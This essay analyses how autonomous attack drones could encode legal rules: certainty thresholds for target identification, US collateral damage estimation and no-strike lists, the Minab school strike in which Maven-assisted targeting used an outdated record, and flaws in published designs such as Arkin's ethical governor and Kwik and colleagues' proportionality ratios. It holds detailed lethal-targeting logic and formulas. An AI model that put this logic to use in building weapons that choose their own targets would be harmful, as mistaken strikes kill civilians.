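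The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $B$, so the drone needs less certainty to attack a more valuable target. If $L$ is 9 and a truck is worth 1, the drone must be more than 90 per cent certain. For a headquarters worth nine trucks it must be more than 50 per cent certain, and for a commander worth 81 trucks, more than 10 per cent. In the last case the formula would allow an attack on a man who is about eight times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander.

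The threshold is lower when holding fire could allow further harm. If a genuine target that escapes attack will go on to do harm $C$, holding fire no longer has a value of zero, and the threshold becomes $L/(L+B+C)$. With $L$ at 9 and $B$ at 1, a truck about to fire rockets at a shelter might have a $C$ of 8, which lowers the threshold from 90 to 50 per cent. The threshold is higher when the drone can wait with little risk. Suppose another pass would show for certain what the truck is, the truck would do no harm in the meantime, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it drives away first. Attacking now gains only 20 per cent of $B$ over waiting, so the threshold rises to about 98 per cent. A drone that can circle safely should therefore need much better evidence than one with a single chance to stop an attack.

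### Whether the value of the target should matter

Schmitt and Schauss defend the sliding threshold by comparing it with proportionality. The law already allows more expected civilian harm when the anticipated military advantage is greater, and they think identifying a target involves the same balance between military necessity and humanity. They can also cite guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says that the acceptable doubt depends partly on the harm an error would cause to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. The moral argument is that wrongly holding fire can kill people, just as wrongly striking can. If an army spares a commander because it is only 85 per cent sure of his identity, his next operation may kill more civilians than a mistaken strike would have.

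The comparison with proportionality has a weakness, though, because proportionality governs harm to people the attacker isn't aiming at, and a misidentified civilian is the intended target. An army may not deliberately shoot one known civilian even if doing so would win a battle. The formula respects that limit, because a known civilian has a $p$ of zero and the threshold is always above zero. But it permits shooting someone who is very likely a civilian if $B$ is large enough. The attacker also chooses the value of $B$ and has an incentive to set it high.

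In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects setting the required certainty solely by balancing the costs of error. At a minimum, he argues, a soldier may not intentionally kill a person without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. In a later book, he requires the evidence of combatant status to clearly outweigh the evidence against it and to be solid enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, he lets the required certainty vary with the costs of error, but he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

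Schmitt and Schauss summarise an example of three armed men who pose no immediate threat. A soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that the men are insurgents before attacking them. If the men instead seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" of that, which is a lower standard. If they seem about to attack many more people, reasonable belief is enough.

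A multiplier on $L$ can represent the moral difference between killing and letting die. When a mistake would put one civilian's life at risk and there is one life to save, weighing the two equally gives a threshold of 50 per cent. If killing weighs nine times as much as failing to save, the threshold is 90 per cent. Haque does not propose a multiplier, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle its value.

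Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum level of certainty but would set it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the person is more likely than not a combatant. She argues that giving killing extra weight above that threshold would count the same consideration twice, and that soldiers' special duties to one another also weaken the case for it. Schmitt and Schauss report that Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, varies the standard with the kind of target and the setting. He would accept reasonable suspicion for ordinary military equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who appear to be taking part in the fighting. He would require clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from any battlefield.

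For a programmed weapon, combining the formula with a minimum seems the better rule. The software would use whichever threshold is higher, so it could require more certainty than the minimum for low-value targets but would never accept less, however valuable the target. With a minimum of 90 per cent, the threshold for the commander worth 81 trucks would stay at 90 per cent. Ferzan's threshold looks too low for a weapon that makes the same decision many times. If a fleet made 1,000 attacks, each with a 51 per cent probability of a genuine target, about 490 would hit civilians.

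### When the probability itself is unreliable

All these rules assume that the software has the correct value of $p$. Haque's demand for solid evidence matters here, because an estimate of 80 per cent based on one grainy frame should be treated differently from one based on thousands of checked cases. One cautious rule is to replace the single figure with a range of plausible values and attack only if the lowest is above the threshold.

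The number of alerts in a trial limits the success rate a tester can claim for a detector. Suppose a detector raised 20 alerts and all were correct. If its true success rate were 86 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the tester can claim only that the rate is at least about 86 per cent. Claiming at least 90 per cent takes 29 alerts without an error, and claiming at least 99 per cent takes 299. These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the battlefield resembles the test range.

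Testing the detector elsewhere cannot remove uncertainty about the base rate, which is the share of local traffic that is military. If that share is between 2 and 50 per cent, an alert from the detector in the 1,000-vehicle example is right between 39 and 97 per cent of the time. Under the worst-case rule, the drone acts on the 39 per cent figure and holds fire. For an alert to be right 90 per cent of the time, at least 22 per cent of the vehicles must be military. For it to be right 99 per cent of the time, at least 76 per cent must be. A commander can use those figures before launch to decide which roads the drone may patrol.

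Somebody still has to decide how wide a range counts as plausible. If the range is wide enough, the drone never attacks, and a developer under pressure to deliver a useful weapon can narrow it until the drone nearly always attacks.

Where there is no credible range, the software can block attacks outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. It can check the light level, the viewing angle, the system's position and the time since launch against preset limits. Trumbull notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed legal limits on how long, over what area and on what scale autonomous weapons may operate.

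Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when armies use AI to help choose targets, their duty to verify targets must include checking that the AI is accurate and reliable. This seems even more important when no person will look at the target afterwards. But a list of operating limits only covers changes its designers thought of, so a light sensor, for example, won't detect a new kind of camouflage.

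Refusing to attack can also get people killed. Suppose a drone guarding a convoy stops attacking at dusk because the light has fallen below its tested limit, just as the truck it has been following pulls over and its crew unloads a mortar. The American delegation raised this kind of objection during the negotiations on Additional Protocol I, saying that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to presume that doubtful objects were civilian. W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer and combat veteran whom Nasu and Watts quote, wrote that the presumption puts the burden entirely on the force conducting the offensive. An enemy who learns a drone's limits can also exploit them by moving at dusk or by staying close to civilians, which puts those civilians in more danger.

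These harms count against holding fire when people are under attack, but much less when only the drone is at risk, since an army can lose an aircraft without anyone dying. A drone that holds fire can still track the truck, warn the convoy or request another weapon with a human operator. Comparing only the worst outcomes of attacking and of holding fire would be a mistake, because if $C$ is larger than $L$, that comparison favours an attack even with no evidence about who is in the truck. Requiring a minimum level of certainty prevents this, but it also allows some deaths that an attack would have prevented.

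### A reasonable commander and a number in code

The law judges a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2024) uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between judging an act by the evidence and judging it by the facts. A commander who attacks on strong evidence and turns out to be wrong has caused a terrible result but is not necessarily to blame for it. Trumbull stresses that the legal duties apply to people and nobody can delegate them to a machine. For an autonomous drone, then, the law's test applies to the commander's choice to launch it in a particular place with a particular threshold of certainty for using force.

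A fixed threshold has advantages. It doesn't fall when the operator is frightened or angry, lawyers can inspect it before launch, and it makes a moral judgement explicit. Under the formula, setting it at 90 per cent means treating a wrongly struck civilian as nine times as bad as a missed target. But the software compares the threshold with a confidence score based only on what it measures. If the driver is handing out bread, a commander watching the truck may notice, but a classifier trained on vehicle shapes will still return 92 per cent.

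The same threshold also applies to every drone programmed with it. If drones carry out 1,000 attacks at exactly 90 per cent certainty, and the probabilities are accurate, about 100 will hit civilians. Nobody can say in advance which ones, but whoever set the threshold could have predicted the total, so those deaths are harder to excuse as unforeseen mistakes.

The two standards have different effects when an army has fewer people to check targets. Under the American manual, what is reasonable depends partly on the resources reasonably available. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary cut most of the staff who helped commanders avoid civilian harm, after Central Command had warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". A commander could argue that the cuts made fewer checks reasonable.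 Kumar would dispute this, because she holds that any reasonable commander would have had satellite images updated regularly before an attack like the one at Minab. If the software lowers its confidence as records age, a fixed threshold leaves less room for this dispute, because fewer checks mean that fewer attacks are permitted.

Armed forces already express the required level of certainty in words. US troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, US policy in 2013 required "near certainty" about both the target and the absence of harm to non-combatants. Neither standard includes a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, which the law does not set. NDTV reports that the US targeting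 doctrine revised in April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

Whoever sets the minimum certainty a system needs before it uses force is making policy. One sensible arrangement is for senior officials to set that minimum openly and for software to enforce it, as in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", which withholds permission to fire. A commander could raise the minimum for a particular mission but could not lower it during one. This would sometimes stop an attack that a reasonable commander on the scene would have made, and the officials would have to accept the resulting losses in advance.

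## Estimating harm to bystanders

The certainty threshold concerns the object the drone is aiming at, so the drone needs a separate estimate of harm to the clinic, the taxi and anyone walking up from the road. Armed forces use a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict incidental harm before a strike. Incidental harm is death, injury or damage to civilians that an attack causes without aiming at them. The released 2009 and 2015 editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* describe the American version. A 2021 edition also exists, so some details may have changed.

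The method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or a different way of attacking reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. How many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

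In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first question to reflect that the analyst who estimates the harm is not mainly responsible for identifying the target. This division of work makes sense in a large staff, but it means the analyst takes the target's identity as given. If a building identified as a barracks is really a school, the estimate will include people nearby but not the pupils inside.

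### No-strike lists

A no-strike list records civilian and other protected places that forces may not attack. Each regional US command keeps one for its area. Category I, the more sensitive group, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams whose failure would flood civilian areas, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, power and water facilities, and food stores.

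To start a no-strike list, staff search the military's main intelligence database for every facility with a protected function code, such as the one for primary schools. They then add and correct entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks for wrong coordinates, duplicate names and wrong codes. A command may add a place before it is verified if it seems to be at risk. Staff also compare the no-strike list with the target list so that nothing appears on both by mistake.

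This comparison can miss errors in the database because both lists depend on it. If a school still has the code of a naval base, the search does not return the school, and the comparison finds no conflict.

A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, though a hospital is first entitled to a warning and time to comply. Under the 2015 rules, staff then add a second, hostile function code to the record, and the command must take the place off the no-strike list before anyone attacks it. An autonomous drone should not be able to make these changes. It can report armed men entering a clinic, but they may be guards or wounded fighters seeking treatment.

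The software can reject any aim point inside the mapped outline of a place on the list. It also has to include listed places near the target in the harm estimate, because the list does not forbid an attack on a truck sixty metres from a clinic.

### Five levels of analysis

The analyst starts with cautious, general assumptions and makes them more specific only if necessary. At each level, the analyst uses tables based on weapons data to draw a hazard area around the aim point, then checks whether any civilian object is inside it. The names below come from the 2015 edition, and the questions are simplified.

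| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Is anything civilian inside the widest hazard area? |
| 2. General analysis for precision-guided weapons | Is it still inside if the attacker uses only guided weapons? |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Is it still inside with one particular weapon? |
| 4. Refined analysis | Can a different aim point, fuse setting or direction of attack protect it? |
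| 5. Casualty analysis | How many people are still in danger? |

If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the analysis can stop, but if that result depends on a certain weapon or direction of attack, using it becomes a condition of the strike. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which needs more information and time. If a civilian site such as a clinic is still inside the area after the analyst has tried every option at Level 4, someone has to estimate the civilian casualties. The estimate includes involuntary human shields and civilians inside a dual-use target, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town.

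An autonomous drone's software has to store any conditions attached at Level 3 or 4 along with the permission to strike, because those conditions have to hold at the moment of attack. Suppose the analyst cleared the strike only for an approach from the north, which keeps the clinic out of the hazard area. If the drone later turns to avoid gunfire and attacks from the east, the clearance no longer applies.

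The rules of engagement for each operation determine who may approve which strikes, so the required rank varies. Predicted civilian casualties can mean that a strike requires approval from a higher commander. The most sensitive targets go through a separate review that can reach the defence secretary or the president. A drone that has lost its link cannot request approval, so its software should treat "needs higher approval" as "do not attack" unless the higher commander approved that case before launch.

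### The casualty estimate

At Level 5, the analyst multiplies the number of people present by the share expected to be hurt, and adds up the results for all the buildings in the hazard area:

$$E=\sum_i N_i\,f_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people in building $i$ and $f_i$ is the share of them expected to become casualties. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces population tables for the US military that help to estimate $N_i$ by giving the density of people in different kinds of place. Tables of casualty factors give $f_i$.

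In an invented example, the hazard area around the truck contains the clinic, which has 400 square metres of floor, and a block of flats, which has 1,500. By day the clinic has ten people per 100 square metres and the flats have one. At night the clinic has one person per 100 square metres and the flats have six. The attack would hurt 20 per cent of the people in the clinic and 10 per cent of those in the flats, which are further from the truck. These percentages do not describe any real weapon.

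| | People by day | Expected casualties by day | People at night | Expected casualties at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 40 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Flats | 15 | 1.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 55 | 9.5 | 94 | 9.8 |

Waiting until dark would spare most of the patients, but the total harm to bystanders would hardly change because the residents would be at home. The benefit of attacking at night, as Trumbull suggests, therefore depends on who lives nearby.

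The tables give averages. If the clinic is holding a vaccination day and 150 people have come, the daytime estimate should be 31.5 instead of 9.5. Errors in the number of people and the share hurt also multiply. If the true number of people could be anywhere from half to twice the figure in the table, and the share hurt could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the daytime estimate of 9.5 could be as low as about 3 or as high as about 29. A drone that stores only the 9.5 cannot take that uncertainty into account.

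The estimate also leaves out the people in the target itself, who matter if the identification is wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the target is genuine, and a mistaken attack would hurt $H$ civilians inside it, the total expected harm to civilians is

$$E+(1-p)H$$

In the earlier example, a building matched to an old record had about a 69 per cent chance of being the military site. If a misidentified building would hold 100 civilians, and the attack would hurt half of them, the 31 per cent chance of error adds 15.5 expected casualties. An analyst who counted only the two expected casualties among the neighbours would miss most of the total of 17.5. The law treats harm from misidentification separately from harm to neighbours, but a commander ought to see both.

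### What the method leaves out

The American method gives, by its own terms, an inexact prediction of what a strike will do. It leaves out weapons that malfunction or miss because of delivery errors. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored in the target, because nobody can predict them consistently. Drivers, pedestrians and other people passing through are excluded too if analysts cannot foresee their presence from intelligence, so the estimate is the same whether the taxi behind the truck is empty or carrying a family.

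A drone with a working camera could improve on this by counting vehicles and people in the open just before the attack, but it has to correct for those it misses. If tests show that its detector finds 80 per cent of people in the current light, eight detections suggest about ten people. The correction stops working when the detector finds almost nobody. On real night photographs, Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured a detection rate of 2 people in 759. At that rate, a drone looking at ten people would detect none of them about 97 per cent of the time, if each detection is independent. In such conditions the software should discard the count and either use a cautious figure from a table or hold fire.

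Other inputs are beyond the drone's reach:

| Input | Could the drone update it? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and people in the open | Yes, in good visibility | The detector misses people |
| Time of day, its own position and direction of attack | Yes | Jamming can falsify its position |
| Number of people inside buildings | Rarely | The population table is old, or today is unusual |
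| What a building is for | Only in part, from visible signs | The database record is out of date |
| Size of the hazard area | No, it comes from stored tables | The attack differs from the tabulated conditions |
| Explosives or chemicals inside the target | Usually not | Nobody knows they are there |

War quickly makes population tables unreliable. The residents of a block of flats may flee in a day, or its cellar may fill with people from the next street, and the building can look the same from above in either case.

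Under the 2015 instruction, commands should make sure before a strike that the imagery behind the estimate is no more than 90 days old. The force commander can extend this limit to 180 days if there is no sign of change in the area. According to a footnote, the limit does not imply a schedule for updating databases, so an analyst can comply while using an image from last week and a building record from ten years ago.

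### The casualty cut-off value

For years, US forces also used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A strike expected to kill more civilians than this number could still go ahead, but it needed higher approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the number was 30. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the cut-off and that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had approved all of them.

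The United States removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. The value was useful because it was easy to check and meant that a senior person looked at the worst cases. But officers could easily come to treat any strike below it as permitted, even though ten expected deaths might be excessive for a single truck. It also led people to rely on the estimate more than its accuracy justified. With a cut-off of 10, the estimates for the invented strike are just below the limit both by day and by night, even though the plausible range by day is 3 to 29.

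A programmer may be tempted to bring the cut-off back, because software needs a number to compare its estimate with. A safer version would compare the top of the plausible range with the cut-off, so that poor information leads to fewer attacks. It would also stop the drone from attacking when the cut-off is exceeded, because there may be nobody to refer the decision to.

### Predicted and actual casualties

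Testing the estimates would mean comparing predicted casualties with actual casualties over many strikes. Public evidence falls well short of that. In 2011 Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, cited military data showing that fewer than 1 per cent of planned strikes that had gone through the procedure caused collateral damage. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on their visits to the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five had killed civilians, while the US-led coalition's own figures implied about one in 157.

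These two sets of figures cover different campaigns, and McNeal's covers only planned strikes. Neither shows how predicted deaths compared with counted deaths. Comparing the coalition's count with the journalists' is more informative because both cover the same air war, although the journalists sampled only a few areas.

Armies miss civilian deaths because bodies under rubble are not visible from the air and investigators often cannot reach enemy-held ground. They may also record dead civilians as fighters. Deaths from strikes on misidentified targets are especially easy to miss, because an army that believes it has hit a barracks has little reason to look for civilians among the dead.

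Unrecorded deaths can hide the fact that estimates are too low. Suppose analysts predict two deaths for each of 100 strikes, and the strikes kill 400 people. If the army records only a quarter of the deaths, its files show 100 against a prediction of 200. The method then seems to overestimate deaths by a factor of two, when it underestimates them by the same factor. Software that learned from those files would lower its future estimates. To correct for this, investigators would have to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about.

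Claims about newer tools have the same gap. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for advocates' claim that AI targeting through Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the software caused it, because deaths also depend on the number and type of strikes. But the advocates are claiming an improvement, so they need to provide the evidence.

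Casualty counts can remain unsettled even in famous cases. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in the Minab school strike. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) describes the work of Drop Site News reporters, who counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported a much higher death toll than either.

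### The school at Minab

The school at Minab had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The 2015 instruction requires staff to map any protected place inside a military base as a separate facility, assume it is still in civilian use unless they have confirmed otherwise, and count it in the harm estimate. This rule works only if someone has recorded that the place exists. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building itself a legitimate military target.

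Several facts about the cause are now fairly well established. Within a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed to evidence of highly accurate guided weapons, which makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, and the New York Times reported that the inquiry blamed a targeting mistake. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) 12 March summary of the Times report, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand.

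The age of the imagery is less clear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the staff had older or poorer pictures than reported, or they looked at the school without recognising it. If the 90-day rule was still in force, using seven-year-old pictures would have broken it.

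The evidence about AI's role is weaker. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and to help choose weapons. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the school went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day, and that some staff relied too much on the software. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this reporting establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The best-supported explanation is that people and software both failed to correct an old record. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target.

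Central Command's civilian-harm team might have caught the error, but Bloomberg's sources said that it had shrunk from ten people to one and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

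The Pentagon's own findings were still secret in the autumn. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the nearly finished report until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release the report.

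Because the school was wrongly labeled as military, analysts also had no reason to consider the time of day. Under the standard procedure, they count no civilians inside a building recorded as military, whatever the hour. The missiles hit on a school morning, with the children in class. An analyst who knew the building was a school would have had to keep it off the target list. For a strike on the naval base next door, the analyst would have compared day with night, when the classrooms would probably have been empty.

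## Programming the comparison of civilian harm and military advantage

After the software estimates how many bystanders a strike would hurt, it has to determine whether that is too many for the target. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" harm without giving a figure, so somebody has to turn it into an exact instruction before a computer can apply it. Two groups of researchers have published designs for this. One design sorts civilian harm and military advantage into a few levels and looks up the answer in a table, while the other scores each of them and divides one score by the other.

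### The ethical governor

The table is part of the ethical governor, a prototype that Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built in 2009 at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. Another program in the drone proposes attacks, and the governor checks each one before any weapon is released. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the release point, or block the attack.

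The governor's rules are records in a database. Each rule either prohibits or requires an attack, and its record contains a plain description, a legal source, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. For example, the rule protecting cultural property prohibits an attack when the formula "the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark" is true. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory.

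Before the mission, someone also sets a certainty threshold for each class of object. The governor then makes its checks in a fixed order:

1. Does the drone have authority to use lethal force, is there a military need, and has a person accepted responsibility?
2. Is the identification certain enough? If not, the drone holds fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
3. Does any prohibition apply? A single one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the drone tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
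4. Does at least one obligation apply? If not, the drone holds fire.
5. Which weapon and release point would do the least harm, and is that harm acceptable for this target?

The fourth check is stricter than the law, which allows attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. The drone attacks a certain kind of truck only if the rules of engagement require it to.

For the fifth check, the software starts with the most effective weapon. It finds every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining point, it estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the point with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high for the target, it moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable release point,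 it blocks the attack.

This search can miss the least harmful option because it stops at the first acceptable weapon. Suppose a large bomb would kill one bystander, while a small missile would kill nobody and would probably stop the truck too. If one death is within the limit, the software chooses the bomb without testing the missile. A program that compared all the weapons first would fit the duty of precautions better.

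The table below sets the limit. Military necessity runs from 1, for the least important targets, to 5.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
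| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and his colleagues invented these values for their demonstration and called them purely hypothetical. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits, so the extra level makes no difference. At level 5 the table permits everything, but under the law harm can be excessive however important the target is. The table also doesn't define "low". If one expected casualty counts as low, the table forbids the strike on the truck near the clinic when someone rates the truck at level 1 and permits it when they rate it at level 2.

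### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. The drone flew a set route through two zones where it had permission to attack. Targets there had a necessity of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. The designers made the drone propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block.

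In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The software records that the target is inside the permitted zone, that the identification is certain enough, that the target is a gathering of troops and that a cultural landmark is nearby. The landmark triggers the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. The governor blocks the attack without going on to choose a weapon, and reports which rule stopped it.

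The other scenario is similar to the one with the truck beside the clinic. An enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded block of flats to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applies at first, and a rule of engagement requires the drone to attack enemy convoys. The software searches for a release point. It rejects one because the bomb would damage the hospital, and it must also avoid hitting the flats, which would cause more than limited damage. It finds a point from which a guided bomb would destroy the convoy and leave both buildings undamaged. The people in the taxi might die, but the governor classifies this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

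The two protected places got different treatment because of how the rules were written. The cemetery rule blocks any attack near a landmark, whereas the hospital rule only blocks attacks that would damage the hospital. A convoy parked beside a cemetery would therefore have been safer than one parked beside a hospital full of patients, which is hard to justify morally.

Keeping a building undamaged doesn't necessarily protect the people in it. In the invented weapon data, the guided bomb damages structures up to 500 feet away but can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A hospital 1,000 feet from the bomb would pass the damage test, and the danger to its patients could appear only in the casualty estimate.

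These simulations tested the logic with correct information about the scene. The designers called accurate identification in war a major assumption, and the prototype did not show that a drone could tell a funeral from a parade. The governor also ignores any remaining uncertainty once an identification passes the threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, every later check treats targets identified with 91 and 99 per cent confidence the same way. If striking a wrongly identified truck would kill two civilians, the expected harm from that error is 0.18 deaths at 91 per cent confidence and 0.02 at 99 per cent, but the comparison includes neither figure.

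### Scores and legal tests

Kwik and colleagues sketched a two-part system meant to handle probabilities. The first part, which can use neural networks, predicts what each possible attack would do and scores the results. The second part applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that someone can check afterwards which test an attack passed or failed.

Human raters read descriptions of possible results and give each a score for military advantage and another for harm to civilians. A program learns from these examples to score results the raters never saw. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, also allow experts to write the scoring formula, and build up military advantage from narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy.

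The software then multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds them up. Here is how that might look for the truck, with invented numbers:

| Result of the strike | Probability | Advantage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck destroyed, nobody hurt | 70% | 5 | 0 |
| Truck destroyed, two people in the taxi hurt | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| Missile misses and hits the clinic | 10% | 0 | 6 |

The expected advantage is 4.5 and the expected harm is 1. Kwik and colleagues' proportionality test divides the harm by the advantage and compares the result with a limit, $p$:

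$$\frac{IH}{MA}\le p$$

$IH$ is incidental harm and $MA$ is military advantage. The ratio here is about 0.22, so the strike is legal if the limit $p$ is 0.25 and illegal if it is 0.2. The model doesn't set a value for $p$. The raters' scores matter as much as the limit. If they had scored the truck at 4 instead of 5, the ratio would be 0.28 and the strike would be illegal at either limit.

An attack must also pass four tests. It must achieve the minimum advantage the commander has set, and it must not use a weapon banned by treaty. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the software must choose the one that endangers civilians less. The fourth test is meant to minimise harm. If several attacks pass every test, the software ranks them by military advantage.

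### Errors in the rules

Under the test for minimising harm, the software chooses the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.25, so the software chooses the first attack, which does twice as much harm. It would also choose an attack with a harm of 20 and an advantage of 100 over the one with a harm of 1, because the ratio is again 0.2.

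Kwik and colleagues chose a ratio because the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. That is a fair reason if the commander needs the larger advantage, but if an advantage of 4 is enough for the mission, the extra harm is unnecessary. A simple fix would be for the software to discard every attack below the minimum advantage the commander has already set and choose the least harmful of the rest. With a minimum of 4, it would choose the attack with a harm of 1, and with a minimum of 6, the attack with a harm of 2.

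A ratio test also fails when the estimated advantage is zero or negative. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a proportionality assessment in which the balance was lawful at first, but under high uncertainty the advantage fell well below zero while collateral damage stayed high. A harm of 2 divided by an advantage of −1 is −2, which is below any positive limit, so the ratio test on its own would approve an attack that hurts civilians and sets back the attacker. The commander's minimum advantage would rule out such an attack, as long as that minimum is above zero.

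The order of the tests matters too. Zurek and colleagues say the software can run them in parallel. Suppose the attack with the best ratio passes the minimisation test but fails the treaty test because it uses a banned weapon. The second-best attack uses a legal weapon but fails the minimisation test because its ratio isn't the best. No attack passes every test, so the drone holds fire even though it has a lawful option. Removing attacks that use banned weapons before running the minimisation test would fix this.

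Their proportionality formula seems to contain a more serious mistake. The 2023 version replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, which rises as harm falls. As printed, the formula permits an attack if its advantage is no greater than $p$ times the well-being score. With a $p$ of 3 and a well-being score of 2, an advantage of 5 passes and an advantage of 8 fails, although the harm to civilians is the same. A more valuable target should make it easier to justify a given harm. The surrounding text describes the rule correctly, so this is probably a slip, but a programmer who copied the formula would get a drone that rejects attacks because their military advantage is too high. The mistake supports the case for writing legal tests as explicit rules, since a reader can find it by working through an example by hand, and it would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

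### Expected harm and rare disasters

Weighting harms by their probability and adding them up treats some very different attacks as equal. For example, one attack might be certain to kill one civilian, while another has a 98 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 2 per cent chance of killing fifty, because the missile could hit a fuel store next to a shelter. The expected harm is one death in both cases.

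Zurek and colleagues also let the software ignore results whose probability falls below a threshold, partly to save computing time. If that threshold is 5 per cent, the software ignores the possibility of fifty deaths and treats the second attack as harmless. In the truck example, a threshold of 15 per cent would exclude the miss that hits the clinic, reducing the expected harm from 1 to 0.4 and the ratio from 0.22 to 0.09.

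*Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) takes up the general problem of how to combine the uncertainty of an attack with the scores for harm and advantage. A programmer has several options, and they disagree sharply about these two attacks:

| Rule | One certain death | 2% chance of fifty deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths, ignoring results below 5% | 1 | 0 |
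| Expected value of deaths squared | 1 | 50 |
| No attack with over a 1% chance of 20 or more deaths | Permitted | Forbidden |

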